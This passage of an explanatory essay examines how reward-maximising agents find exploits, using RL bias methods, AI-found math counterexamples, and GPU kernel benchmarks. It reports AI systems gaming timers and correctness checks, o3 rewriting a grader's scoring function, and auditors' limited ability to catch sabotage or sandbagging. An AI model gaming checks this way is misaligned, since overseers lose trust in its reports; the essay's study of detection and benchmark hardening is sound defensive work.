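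A false reward is a worse problem for an optimistic agent than a hidden one. If the boat's agent tries the lagoon, the high score confirms its estimate, and the bonus for rarely tried actions will have helped it find the lagoon sooner. The same is true of the household robot and its shower. Optimism corrects errors in predicting observed reward, but when that reward is misspecified or can be tampered with, optimism speeds up the discovery of exploits.

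### Evidence that either bias can help

Even when the reward is correct, experiments don't favor one direction of bias everywhere. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, tested this with a variant of the lottery used to demonstrate overestimation. Moving right still earns 0, and moving left now leads to eight actions, whose rewards vary by up to 1 point either way around a common mean. They set the mean to +0.1 in one version and −0.1 in the other (these are the values with their plotted results, though the text gives ±1), and averaged 5,000 runs:

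- With a mean of +0.1, the agent should go left. Q-learning, which overestimates, learned this fastest. Double Q-learning underestimated so much that it settled on a worse policy.
- With a mean of −0.1, the agent should go right. Every method learned this, and double Q-learning was the fastest.

Overestimation draws an agent toward noisy parts of the environment, which helps if those parts are good and wastes time if they are bad.

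Lan and colleagues' own algorithm lets the designer choose the bias. It keeps *N* estimates of each action's value and uses the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i\le N} Q_i(s',a').$$

With *N* = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and each added estimate lowers the minimum. If all *M* actions are equally good and the errors are independent and uniform between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, the average bias is

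$$\gamma\tau\left[1 - 2\prod_{k=1}^{M}\frac{k}{k+1/N}\right].$$

For the boat with five actions, errors of up to 100 points and a discount factor of 0.99, this gives:

| Number of estimates | Average bias in one update, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | +66 |
| 2 | +26 |
| 3 | about 0 |
| 4 | −17 |
| 8 | −51 |

A designer can use the formula to get zero bias, but the lottery shows that zero isn't always best. On seven simple games, a neural-network version of the algorithm did as well as or better than its competitors, averaged over 20 runs. However, Lan and colleagues chose the number of estimates from two to nine, so the result partly reflects the freedom to tune the bias. On two games where they compared settings, using more estimates slowed early learning but raised the final score.

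Actor-critic methods raise the same issue, because many of them use the lower of two critics' values as a lower bound on an action's value. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) described a resulting problem they called "pessimistic underexploration", in which the actor concentrates on a peak in the lower bound, even if the peak is an error, and stops trying the actions that would reveal the error. They kept the lower bound for learning but used an upper bound to choose which actions to try. Suppose the critics value one action at 1,080 and 1,010 points and another at 1,200 and 900. The agent learns from the lower values, 1,010 and 900, which favor the first action. To explore, it scores each action by averaging the two values and adding a multiple of half the gap between them. With a multiple of 2, the scores are 1,115 and 1,350, so it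 moves toward the second action. The method also keeps exploration close to the current policy, partly to make catastrophic actions less likely.

*Wasserstein Barycenter Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) found only a modest effect in a later comparison. The optimistic method beat Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method that uses the lower of two critics' estimates, on two simulated robots and lost to it on two others. It scored 5,867 to SAC's 5,307 on a four-legged robot and 4,850 to SAC's 5,087 on a humanoid. On one robot, each method's scores had a spread of over 2,000 points, far larger than the difference between the two methods. A new method that blends an optimistic and a pessimistic policy averaged higher than SAC on all four robots.

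Optimism helped more when the actor was very small. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) cut SAC's actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights, which would let a robot's controller run with less computation. The small actors performed worse, and their critics underestimated values. A full-size actor trained on data that small actors had collected also performed worse, which suggests that poor exploration was a large part of the problem. Using the average or maximum of the two critics' values, instead of the lower one, often restored much of the lost performance, and on one task a small actor then beat the ordinary full-size one. Other changes also raised the value estimates but barely improved performance, so underestimation can't be the whole explanation.

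The clearest recent evidence comes from Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, who varied the strength of pessimism while keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed. The penalty was a multiple of the predicted noise in a single step. These are four of the nine tasks, with five runs per setting:

| Task | No penalty | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
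| Four-legged robot | 5,264 | 7,082 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| Running robot | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |

Using no penalty worked best on three of the nine tasks, the smallest penalty on four, and a stronger one on two. Scores were lower when the critic's values were well above or well below the actual returns. Özalp found no way to choose the penalty in advance.

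Özalp also argues that an agent should penalize noise but not a lack of data, because it should explore actions it knows little about. On eight of the nine tasks, the new algorithm beat a version that used the lower of two critics' estimates, but Özalp tuned the new algorithm's penalty separately for each task, which weakens this evidence.

### Two surprising results that were real

In mathematics, excessive doubt about high estimates can lead people to miss real improvements. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. With a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed $\delta > 0$, there are arrangements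 of arbitrarily many points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs. Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains reflections by nine mathematicians, which suggest that low expectations had kept people from looking. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Sawin explains that the most natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to replace the whole numbers with a richer number system, but this gives the same bound whichever system one picks. The improvement comes from using a sequence of ever more complex systems, which the first attempt gives no reason to try. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of this step, but found it too daunting. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right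 expertise would have found the counterexample if it had looked, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Like the boat's right-hand channel, the approach had a low estimate that nobody tested. Most of the model's recorded reasoning, by contrast, went into trying to build a counterexample.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this quantity is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample:

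$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can recover the input from the output.

There was good reason to doubt the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture before it was checked. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calculates that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant all have to vanish, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. But Tao calls the check "an extremely quick verification". Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program on the day it was announced.

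Some AI systems rejected the result. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) reports asking Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found, which may only reflect outdated training data. *One Tiny Map*, a personal blog post by Aragon, describes an AI that rejected the news partly because people so often claim to have solved famous problems. That is a sensible prior, but anyone with the formula could have checked the result in minutes.

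### What a cheap check replaces

Bayes' rule shows how good a check has to be. Suppose one claim in 1,000 is right, and the check passes every correct claim and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The probability that a claim is right after passing is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999f}.$$

If *f*, the share of wrong claims that pass the check, is one in a million, a claim that passes has a 99.9% probability of being right. That probability would still be 91% if only one claim in 100,000 were right, so a large error in judging how plausible such claims are would matter little. If *f* is 1%, the probability is only 9% and depends heavily on how plausible such claims are. An easy check removes most of the need to judge plausibility only if the share of wrong claims it passes is much smaller than the share of claims that are right.

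The two discoveries and a genuine 64-fold speedup in GPU code show that rejecting a result only because it is large or strange can mean rejecting a real one. The discoveries don't show how often surprising results are real, because people heard about them only after they had held up. Wood points out that looking only at the unit distance result leaves out all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof.

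Longer arguments also take more work to check. Checking the unit distance proof required specialists, and Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, notes that it went fairly smoothly because the simplified argument fits in a few pages. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

A check must also be independent of the reward it tests. Rerunning the boat race would confirm that the lagoon yields a high score, but watching a replay would show that the boat never finishes. For medical advice or an essay, there is often no equivalent of the replay. The results may take years to appear, or the only test may be another person's or model's opinion, which can share the error that produced the high score.

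## Whether size tells errors from discoveries: evidence from GPU code

GPU code is a good test of whether an agent should distrust a result because it is large. The return is the program's speed, which anyone with the same hardware can measure again, and the hardware sets an upper limit on it. AI systems have also produced results that looked far too good, some false and some genuine.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once, and most AI models run on GPUs. Developers call the small programs that run on it *kernels*, and often write them in CUDA, a programming platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Writing fast kernels takes rare expertise, so researchers have tried to get language models to do it. A common test is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that range from single operations, such as multiplying two matrices, to whole neural networks. Each task comes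 with a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The language model writes a replacement. The test software compares the outputs of the two programs on random inputs, then times both. The reward is the speedup:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{time taken by the reference program}}{\text{time taken by the new one}}.$$

A speedup of 2 means the new kernel takes half as long. The designers want kernels that do the same job faster, but the observed reward also depends on the correctness check and the timer, either of which can be faulty.

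### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses several language models to write and improve kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x". *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes how the system generated 40 candidate kernels for each task and gave the models the best earlier kernels to improve on. It found a kernel at least as fast as the reference on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52x, and a few speedups were above 50x.

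Outside testers found problems within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle bug. Another user helped Sakana find a memory-handling flaw in the test software that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana's statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), acknowledged that this had happened "in a number of cases". The revised version of Lange and colleagues' report puts it at "a small percentage of cases" and says that the system had found a way to "cheat". Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed up training* reports Ha as saying that preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10% to 100% (a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times).

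The revised report also says the team checked its top kernels for accuracy and signs of cheating. If these checks came before the announcement, they missed the flaw. Sakana has since replaced its announcement with a page for *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which presents a stricter benchmark and says existing ones have exploitable loopholes.

A large speedup can also be correct but useless. The revised report still lists a more than 80-fold speedup on a task that filters a three-dimensional grid of numbers, shifts the results so that each group averages zero, and then takes the overall average. With standard settings, the answer is zero for every input, so a kernel could skip all the work and still be correct. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's creators, describes similar defects, including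 tasks whose output was always 1. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had earlier excluded 43 tasks for reasons that included constant outputs.

### CUDA-L1's rules for large speedups

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write kernels, with the speedup as its reward. They first made the measurements less noisy. They ran each test for 30 minutes on a GPU with no other work, and ran the reference and new kernels in random order tens of thousands of times or more. They divided the measurements into seven groups, discarded results that varied too much between groups, and otherwise took the median of the group averages.

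False large speedups still appeared occasionally, which Li and colleagues attribute to unstable behavior of the GPU. They added three rules that depend on size:

1. If a speedup is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, measure it again on another GPU of the same type. Accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10%.
2. If the reward jumps sharply, have a second language model check the kernel for signs of cheating.
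3. Limit each normalized reward to 1.5.

The first rule works well against chance error because, as in van Hasselt's double estimator, the second measurement is not used to choose the kernel. Suppose a glitch affects one measurement in 1,000, independently on each GPU. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the false speedups would pass the second measurement, because the second GPU would also need a glitch of nearly the same size.

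The second rule uses size only to decide when to look more closely. Its reliability depends on the model that does the checking, which developers may need to harden against the kernels it judges.

The third rule does less than it seems to. During training, the model writes a group of kernels for the same task. Each kernel's normalized reward is its speedup minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight kernels have speedups of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 18, and the last is false. The table shows what happens to the two highest, and what would have happened if the last speedup had been 2 or 1,000 instead:

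| Highest speedup in the group | Its normalized reward | After the limit | Normalized reward of the kernel with a speedup of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.39 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 18 | 2.64 | 1.5 | −0.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 1.5 | −0.38 |

Normalization has already removed most of the difference between 18 and 1,000, and the limit removes the rest. But the false kernel still gets the highest reward in its group, so training still favors it. It also raises the group's average so much that the kernel with a real 30% gain gets a negative reward. The limit slows the move toward an exploit but doesn't reverse it, and it treats a real breakthrough the same way. Li and colleagues justify the value of 1.5 by noting that a 1.5-fold speedup is already substantial, but the limit applies to the normalized reward, not the speedup.

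### A false 18-fold speedup and a real 64-fold one

The model that Li and colleagues trained exploited a fault in KernelBench's timing by arranging a kernel's work so that the timer recorded only part of it. It did this in 82 of the 250 kernels, and the overall measured speedup was 18-fold, although the calculations took as long as before. If 18 is the average over all 250 tasks, and the other 168 kernels averaged between 1 and 3, the 82 false speedups must have averaged about 50.

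Measuring these kernels again on a second GPU doesn't help. The rule assumes that errors differ from one GPU to the next, but both GPUs run the same timing code, which leaves out the same work and gives nearly the same result. The household robot's faulty sensor likewise shows the same reward on every visit to the shower. If half of all large speedups are real and half come from this fault, almost all of both kinds will pass the second measurement, and about half of those that pass will still be false.

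The same project also produced a genuine result that was just as striking. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference program performs every multiplication, including those by zero. But each row of the answer is the corresponding row of the second matrix multiplied by a single number. If the diagonal matrix has *N* rows and the other has *M* columns, this shortcut reduces the number of multiplications from $N^2M$ to $NM$. Li and colleagues' model found it and achieved a 64-fold speedup. The AI CUDA Engineer achieved a speedup of about 57-fold on the same task with a different type of GPU.

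A rule that rejected every speedup above 50 would have rejected this genuine one. The false and genuine results were about the same size, and both would have passed a second measurement. Only the genuine one has an explanation that anyone can check with a line of algebra. Further predictions follow from that explanation, such as that the number of multiplications saved will grow with the size of the matrix.

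### How the headline figures changed

Li and colleagues first reported an average speedup of 17.7 in *CUDA-L1*. In the paper's Hugging Face discussion, a reader wrote that several people had independently tested the kernels and found severe errors in every task they examined. The complaints included faulty timing, slow reference programs and kernels that passed the correctness check but gave wrong results. The reader had picked five tasks at random and, after fixing the problems, found speedups below 1.5. The CUDA-L1 team replied that it had corrected the timing and added comparisons with faster reference programs.

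The table compares the results on the GPU that Li and colleagues used for training:

| Speedup | Early version | Current version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 17.7 | 3.12 | −82% |
| 25th percentile | 1.22 | 1.17 | −4% |
| Median | 1.81 | 1.42 | −22% |
| 75th percentile | 7.08 | 2.25 | −68% |
| Highest | 449 | 120 | −73% |

The early average of 17.7 is so close to the false 18-fold speedup that the two may be the same result. The text that reports this average already includes the rule about measuring again on another GPU, so the rule did not prevent the inflated figure.

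The comparison is also the best evidence that a speedup's size helps tell errors from discoveries. The lowest quarter of the results hardly changed, while the highest quarter shrank by more than two thirds, so the errors were concentrated among the large speedups. An average of 3.12 over 250 tasks adds up to 780, so at most 15 kernels can have real speedups of 50 or more. Since the 82 false speedups probably averaged about 50, false speedups of that size may well have outnumbered real ones. Someone who saw a 50-fold speedup in this project had good reason to doubt it, even though the 64-fold one was real. This resembles the earlier example with 1% corrupt readings, where a high enough reading was more likely to be corrupt than genuine.

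A rule that examines only speedups above 3 would miss smaller errors. The same reader argued that speedups between about 1 and 3 usually came from ordinary PyTorch features that the new kernel used and the reference program did not. Li and colleagues added one such feature to the reference, CUDA graphs, which reduce the delay in starting kernels. The median speedup was then 1.20, and 147 of the 229 kernels that worked in this comparison were faster than the reference. An unfair comparison can therefore account for much of a typical gain without producing an implausible result.

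### Comparing a result with the limits of the hardware

A speedup threshold such as 3 is based on experience of typical speedups. Hardware limits are a firmer test, because a chip can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends calculating the shortest time in which the hardware could complete a task and comparing it with the measured time.

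Its example is multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The task takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second in the number format used, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the answer moves about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The chip can compute and move data at the same time, so the limit is the longer time, 0.138 milliseconds. The lab concludes that "something is wrong" if a kernel finishes in less time than that.

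This test doesn't require a prior over speedups or a list of known exploits. Like the known maximum return in Thrun and Schwartz's robot task, the limit can be used to identify some errors by their size alone. The lab also recommends checking times very close to the limit, because it assumes perfect efficiency, which real kernels rarely achieve. It advises inspecting every high-scoring output too, because new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the known ones.

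Measured speedups can also be too small. Many of the original KernelBench tasks took only microseconds, so the fixed delay in starting a kernel made up much of the measured time. If starting takes 5 microseconds and a new kernel cuts the computation time from 8 microseconds to 2, the total falls from 13 to 7. The measured speedup is then 1.9, although the real one is 4. The lab made the tasks longer to reduce this effect, taking one simple operation from 0.013 milliseconds to almost 7 milliseconds.

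Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, turned the hardware limit into the basis of a benchmark at NVIDIA. It has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. For each one, their software calculates a "speed of light" (SOL) time:

$$T_{\text{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right).$$

The score compares a kernel's time $T_k$ with this limit and with the time $T_b$ of an already optimized program:

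$$S = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{T_k-T_{\text{SOL}}}{T_b-T_{\text{SOL}}}}.$$

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the optimized program takes 100. A kernel that also takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 60 scores 0.83, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A kernel that appeared to take 40 would score 1.25, which should be impossible. Lin and colleagues treat such a score as a reason to check whether the kernel cheated and whether the limit is right.

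The second part of the audit matters because the limit depends on the software's assumptions about how a task must be done. The software uses the reference program and the dimensions of the inputs, but not their values, so Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss savings that structured or repeated data make possible.

If one of the two matrices in the H100 example is diagonal, a limit based on the full multiplication is still 0.138 milliseconds. But the shortcut only has to read one full matrix and write another, about 67 megabytes in total, and the arithmetic takes almost no time. It could finish in 0.020 milliseconds, nearly seven times faster than the supposed limit. That limit applies to only one way of doing the task, so a test that automatically rejected anything faster would discard a correct and useful discovery, of the kind researchers hope these agents will make.

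A correct kernel could also beat the limit if the task itself is flawed, for example because its answer is always zero. To find such flaws, Lin and colleagues ran an AI optimizer on every candidate task before releasing the benchmark. They removed tasks where the optimizer could get a high speedup by exploiting an ambiguity in the instructions.

### Errors that look ordinary

The optimizer's kernels also show how many exploits a benchmark has to catch by other means. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

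| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Interfering with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work that the timer did not record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reusing saved answers | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

These rejections came from runtime checks and from a language model that read the kernels' code. The hardware limit wasn't used to make them, so the 14.5% doesn't measure how many exploits the limit can detect.

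The most common exploit, calculating with fewer digits, would be especially hard to detect from the speedup. The kernel loses accuracy but really does finish sooner, so timing it on another GPU would confirm the speedup, which can be large and still well short of the limit. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the input and output formats match and the answers stay within tight tolerances, because some tasks don't need all the digits. The same change, with the same speedup, can therefore be a legitimate optimization in one task and cheating in another.

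Lin and colleagues also compared each kernel's speedup with its distance from the hardware limit, meaning its time divided by the limit. The correlation was only 0.10 (on logarithmic scales). Two invented tasks show why the same speedup can mean such different things:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| Hardware limit | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Highest possible speedup | 200 | 2 |
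| Time implied by a speedup of 2.5 | 40 ms | 0.4 ms (impossible) |
| Time implied by a speedup of 10 | 10 ms | 0.1 ms (impossible) |

On task A, a tenfold speedup is unsurprising, because it leaves the kernel 20 times slower than the limit. On task B, a speedup of 2.5 is impossible unless the kernel uses a better method, yet CUDA-L1's threshold of 3 would not flag it. A large speedup often means only that the reference program was slow. A fixed threshold will waste checks on tasks like A and miss false results on tasks like B, so an agent should judge each result against what is possible on that task.

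Speedup is still related to how good a kernel is. It had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of the possible time saving that the kernel achieved. On task A, the tenfold speedup achieves 90% of that saving, even though the kernel is far from the limit. Lin and colleagues calculated these correlations to compare measures of performance, and neither shows how well the size of a speedup predicts cheating.

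The size of a speedup is most useful as a reason to investigate. Repeating the measurement removes most chance errors, and comparing the result with a hardware limit shows whether it is impossible with the assumed method. Neither test can distinguish a moderate exploit from a moderate improvement, and a result beyond the limit can still be a discovery, since the code may use a different method. In both the Sakana and CUDA-L1 cases, outsiders found the faults by examining the code and running their own tests, which did not have the same errors as the original tests.

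The designers of the boat race could set a similar limit by calculating the most targets a boat can hit at top speed. If 50,000 points were above that limit, they would know to look for a bug or a mistake in their calculation. But the agent that circled the lagoon scored on average only 20% more than human players, and the boat really hit those targets, so no physical limit could have revealed the problem.

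## Whether learned skepticism generalizes or is gamed

Outsiders found the errors in both kernel projects, but an agent that produces thousands of results a day can't wait for them to do so. The agent, or a program that monitors it, has to decide which results to doubt. Nobody can list every error in advance, so most proposals rely on skepticism learned from past errors. That skepticism also has to work on new kinds of errors, which optimization makes more likely because only unknown exploits still earn reward once the known ones are blocked.

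### Caution tuned by the return

Özalp found no way to choose the best strength of pessimism for a task in advance. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism*, by Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), has the agent find the setting by trial and error during training. Two critics estimate each action's value, and the agent scores the action by

$$\text{average of the estimates} + \beta \times \text{their spread}.$$

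At the start of each episode, the agent picks $\beta$ from a short list, such as −1 (cautious) and 0 (neutral). At the end, it checks how much its return has changed since the previous episode.

This makes the choice of caution a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and sees only what that machine pays. As *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains, the player must balance using the machine that looks best against trying the others to find out which one really is. The agent keeps a weight $w_j$ for each setting *j*, picks that setting with probability $p_j$, and then updates the weight of the setting it used:

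$$p_j = \frac{e^{w_j}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}, \qquad w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\,\frac{f}{p_j}.$$

Here *f* is the change in return and $\eta$ is a step size. Dividing by $p_j$ compensates for rarely used settings getting few updates.

Suppose both critics value the boat's usual route at 1,000 points, but they value a new channel at 1,400 and 900. If the spread is half the gap between them, the channel scores 1,150 under the neutral setting and 900 under the cautious one, so the boat enters the channel only when the agent is neutral. If the channel returns 800 points, every switch to neutral loses 200 points, and the agent learns to be cautious. If the channel returns 1,200, every switch to neutral gains 200. With changes measured in units of 200 points and $\eta$ = 0.1, one switch to neutral and one switch back then raise the probability of the neutral setting from 50% to 60%.

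Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best degree of optimism also changes during training. Their method outperformed methods with a fixed degree on several simulated control tasks. In those tasks the reward was correct, so a higher return meant a better policy.

Now suppose the new channel leads to the lagoon, which also returns 1,200 points. The agent gains the same 200 points and moves toward the neutral setting just as quickly. Its caution was keeping the boat out of the lagoon, but the update reduces that caution as if it were a mistake. After enough laps, both critics value the lagoon at 1,200, the spread between them disappears, and the agent steers the boat there even at the cautious setting.

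| Why the estimate is high | Return when the agent acts on it | What the agent learns about caution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error | Lower than estimated | Be more cautious |
| Extrapolation error | Usually lower than estimated | Be more cautious |
| Misspecified reward | As high as estimated | Be less cautious |
| Tampering | As high as estimated | Be less cautious |
| Genuine discovery | As high as estimated | Be less cautious |

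A developer who tries several penalties, thresholds or caps by hand and keeps the one with the highest observed score has the same problem. The tuning needs some information about true reward. Suppose a supervisor watches one race in 20, chosen at random, and scores it by whether the boat finishes. An agent that tuned its caution on those races alone would learn to stay out of the lagoon, but it would have only a twentieth of the data and would learn to doubt only exploits that the supervisor can recognize.

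### Detectors separate from the reward

A separate detector avoids the conflict of interest, since finding an exploit doesn't lower its own score. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt treated detecting reward hacking as anomaly detection. They had found that reward hacking often involves an abrupt change in an agent's behavior, and noted that the true reward may be visible only sporadically or not at all in applications such as traffic control or the response to COVID.

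Pan and colleagues' benchmark, Polynomaly, gives the detector a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable but not the best possible. The detector must label other policies as acceptable or problematic. To set the correct labels, the researchers averaged each policy's true reward over 5 to 32 runs, and one of them labeled each policy by comparing it with the others. They used small to medium-sized models as the trusted policies because these earned a reasonable true reward without reward hacking.

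A detector of this kind could easily catch the boat in the lagoon, since a trusted boat follows the course. But a boat that found a legitimate shortcut would also move differently from the trusted one. The trusted policy is deliberately not the best available, so every large improvement on it is an anomaly. The comparison best suits an operator who would rather forgo improvements than risk a catastrophe.

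Language models can also serve as detectors, by reading the record of an agent's work and judging whether it did the job. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested such judges on programming problems where agents could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding tests the agent had not seen improved detection only slightly.

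Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested such auditors on very large numbers of records. They used METR's collection of logs from AI agents working on software and research tasks, which human reviewers had labeled for misbehavior. Their auditors included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent logs, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides how capable it is. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a figure of about 98% for reward hacking.

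In one log, OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to build a system that solves programming problems. It noticed that it shared a code library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every submission passed. All the auditors recognized this as reward hacking, but they missed some subtler cases.

### How often an alarm is right

How far to trust an alarm depends on how common hacking is. If a share *p* of results are hacked, the detector catches a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest ones, then Bayes' rule gives

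$$P(\text{hacked}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}.$$

With 98% detection and 5% false alarms, 10,000 results would produce:

| Share of results that are hacked | Hacks caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 14.5% | 1,421 | 428 | 77% |
| 50% | 4,900 | 250 | 95% |

The two middle rows correspond roughly to real cases. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for actual work. Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of the submissions to their benchmark of GPU kernels. The same detector could therefore be quite useful for the kernels but raise mostly false alarms about everyday coding. For 90% of its alarms to be right at the 2% rate, it would need a false-alarm rate of about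 0.2%, and a threshold that strict would probably miss more hacks.

The size of a result can help here, because the base rate of false results varies with size. In the CUDA-L1 project, false speedups of 50-fold or more may well have outnumbered real ones. If half of all such speedups are false, and the detector is as accurate on them as on other results, an alarm about one of them is right 95% of the time. An operator with little time could therefore audit the largest results first. But auditing only those would miss many exploits that produce ordinary speedups, such as calculating with too few digits.

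Hall and Thompson concluded that the auditors they tested are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every instance, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The estimate works because false alarms occur at a known rate. If a share *a* of all results raise an alarm, then

$$p = \frac{a-f}{d-f}.$$

When 6.9% of results raise an alarm, about 2% are hacked, although nobody knows which ones. This estimate is sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate, *f*. If the true rate were 6%, the same 6.9% would mean that only about 1% are hacked.

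All these figures also hold only if misbehavior in use looks like misbehavior in the test logs. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports much weaker detection on a harder task, in which auditors looked for deliberate sabotage in the records of whole research projects. After 90 minutes, they gave a sabotaged record a higher suspicion score than an honest one only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. At one threshold they caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest work. A lower threshold raised those figures to 82% and 73%. If 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of those flagged at the first threshold would be, compared with 1% of projects picked at random.

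Developers may also want to penalize an agent in training when a detector raises an alarm, but penalizing the cases it catches can teach the agent to conceal the rest. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about auditing in an economic model.

### Hacker-fixer loops

A developer can repair the verifier so that hacked results no longer earn a reward, instead of flagging them afterward. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how many verifiers need repair. They gave three leading language models 1,968 command-line tasks and told the models to pass without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%) without seeing the verifiers' code.

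Many of these tasks had more than one weakness. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display that supported three screen sizes. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process that looked like the display, and some replaced the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the expected answer. A verifier that blocked only one of these tricks would still accept the other two.

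Zhong and colleagues therefore repair verifiers in a loop with three roles, usually all played by language models:

1. A hacker tries up to three times to pass the verifier without doing the task. If it fails every time, the loop ends.
2. A fixer changes the verifier to reject the successful exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If its solution no longer passes, the program undoes the change and sends the failure back to the fixer.

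The loop then repeats with the new verifier, for up to ten rounds. The solver is there because a verifier that rejects everything would also be immune to exploits.

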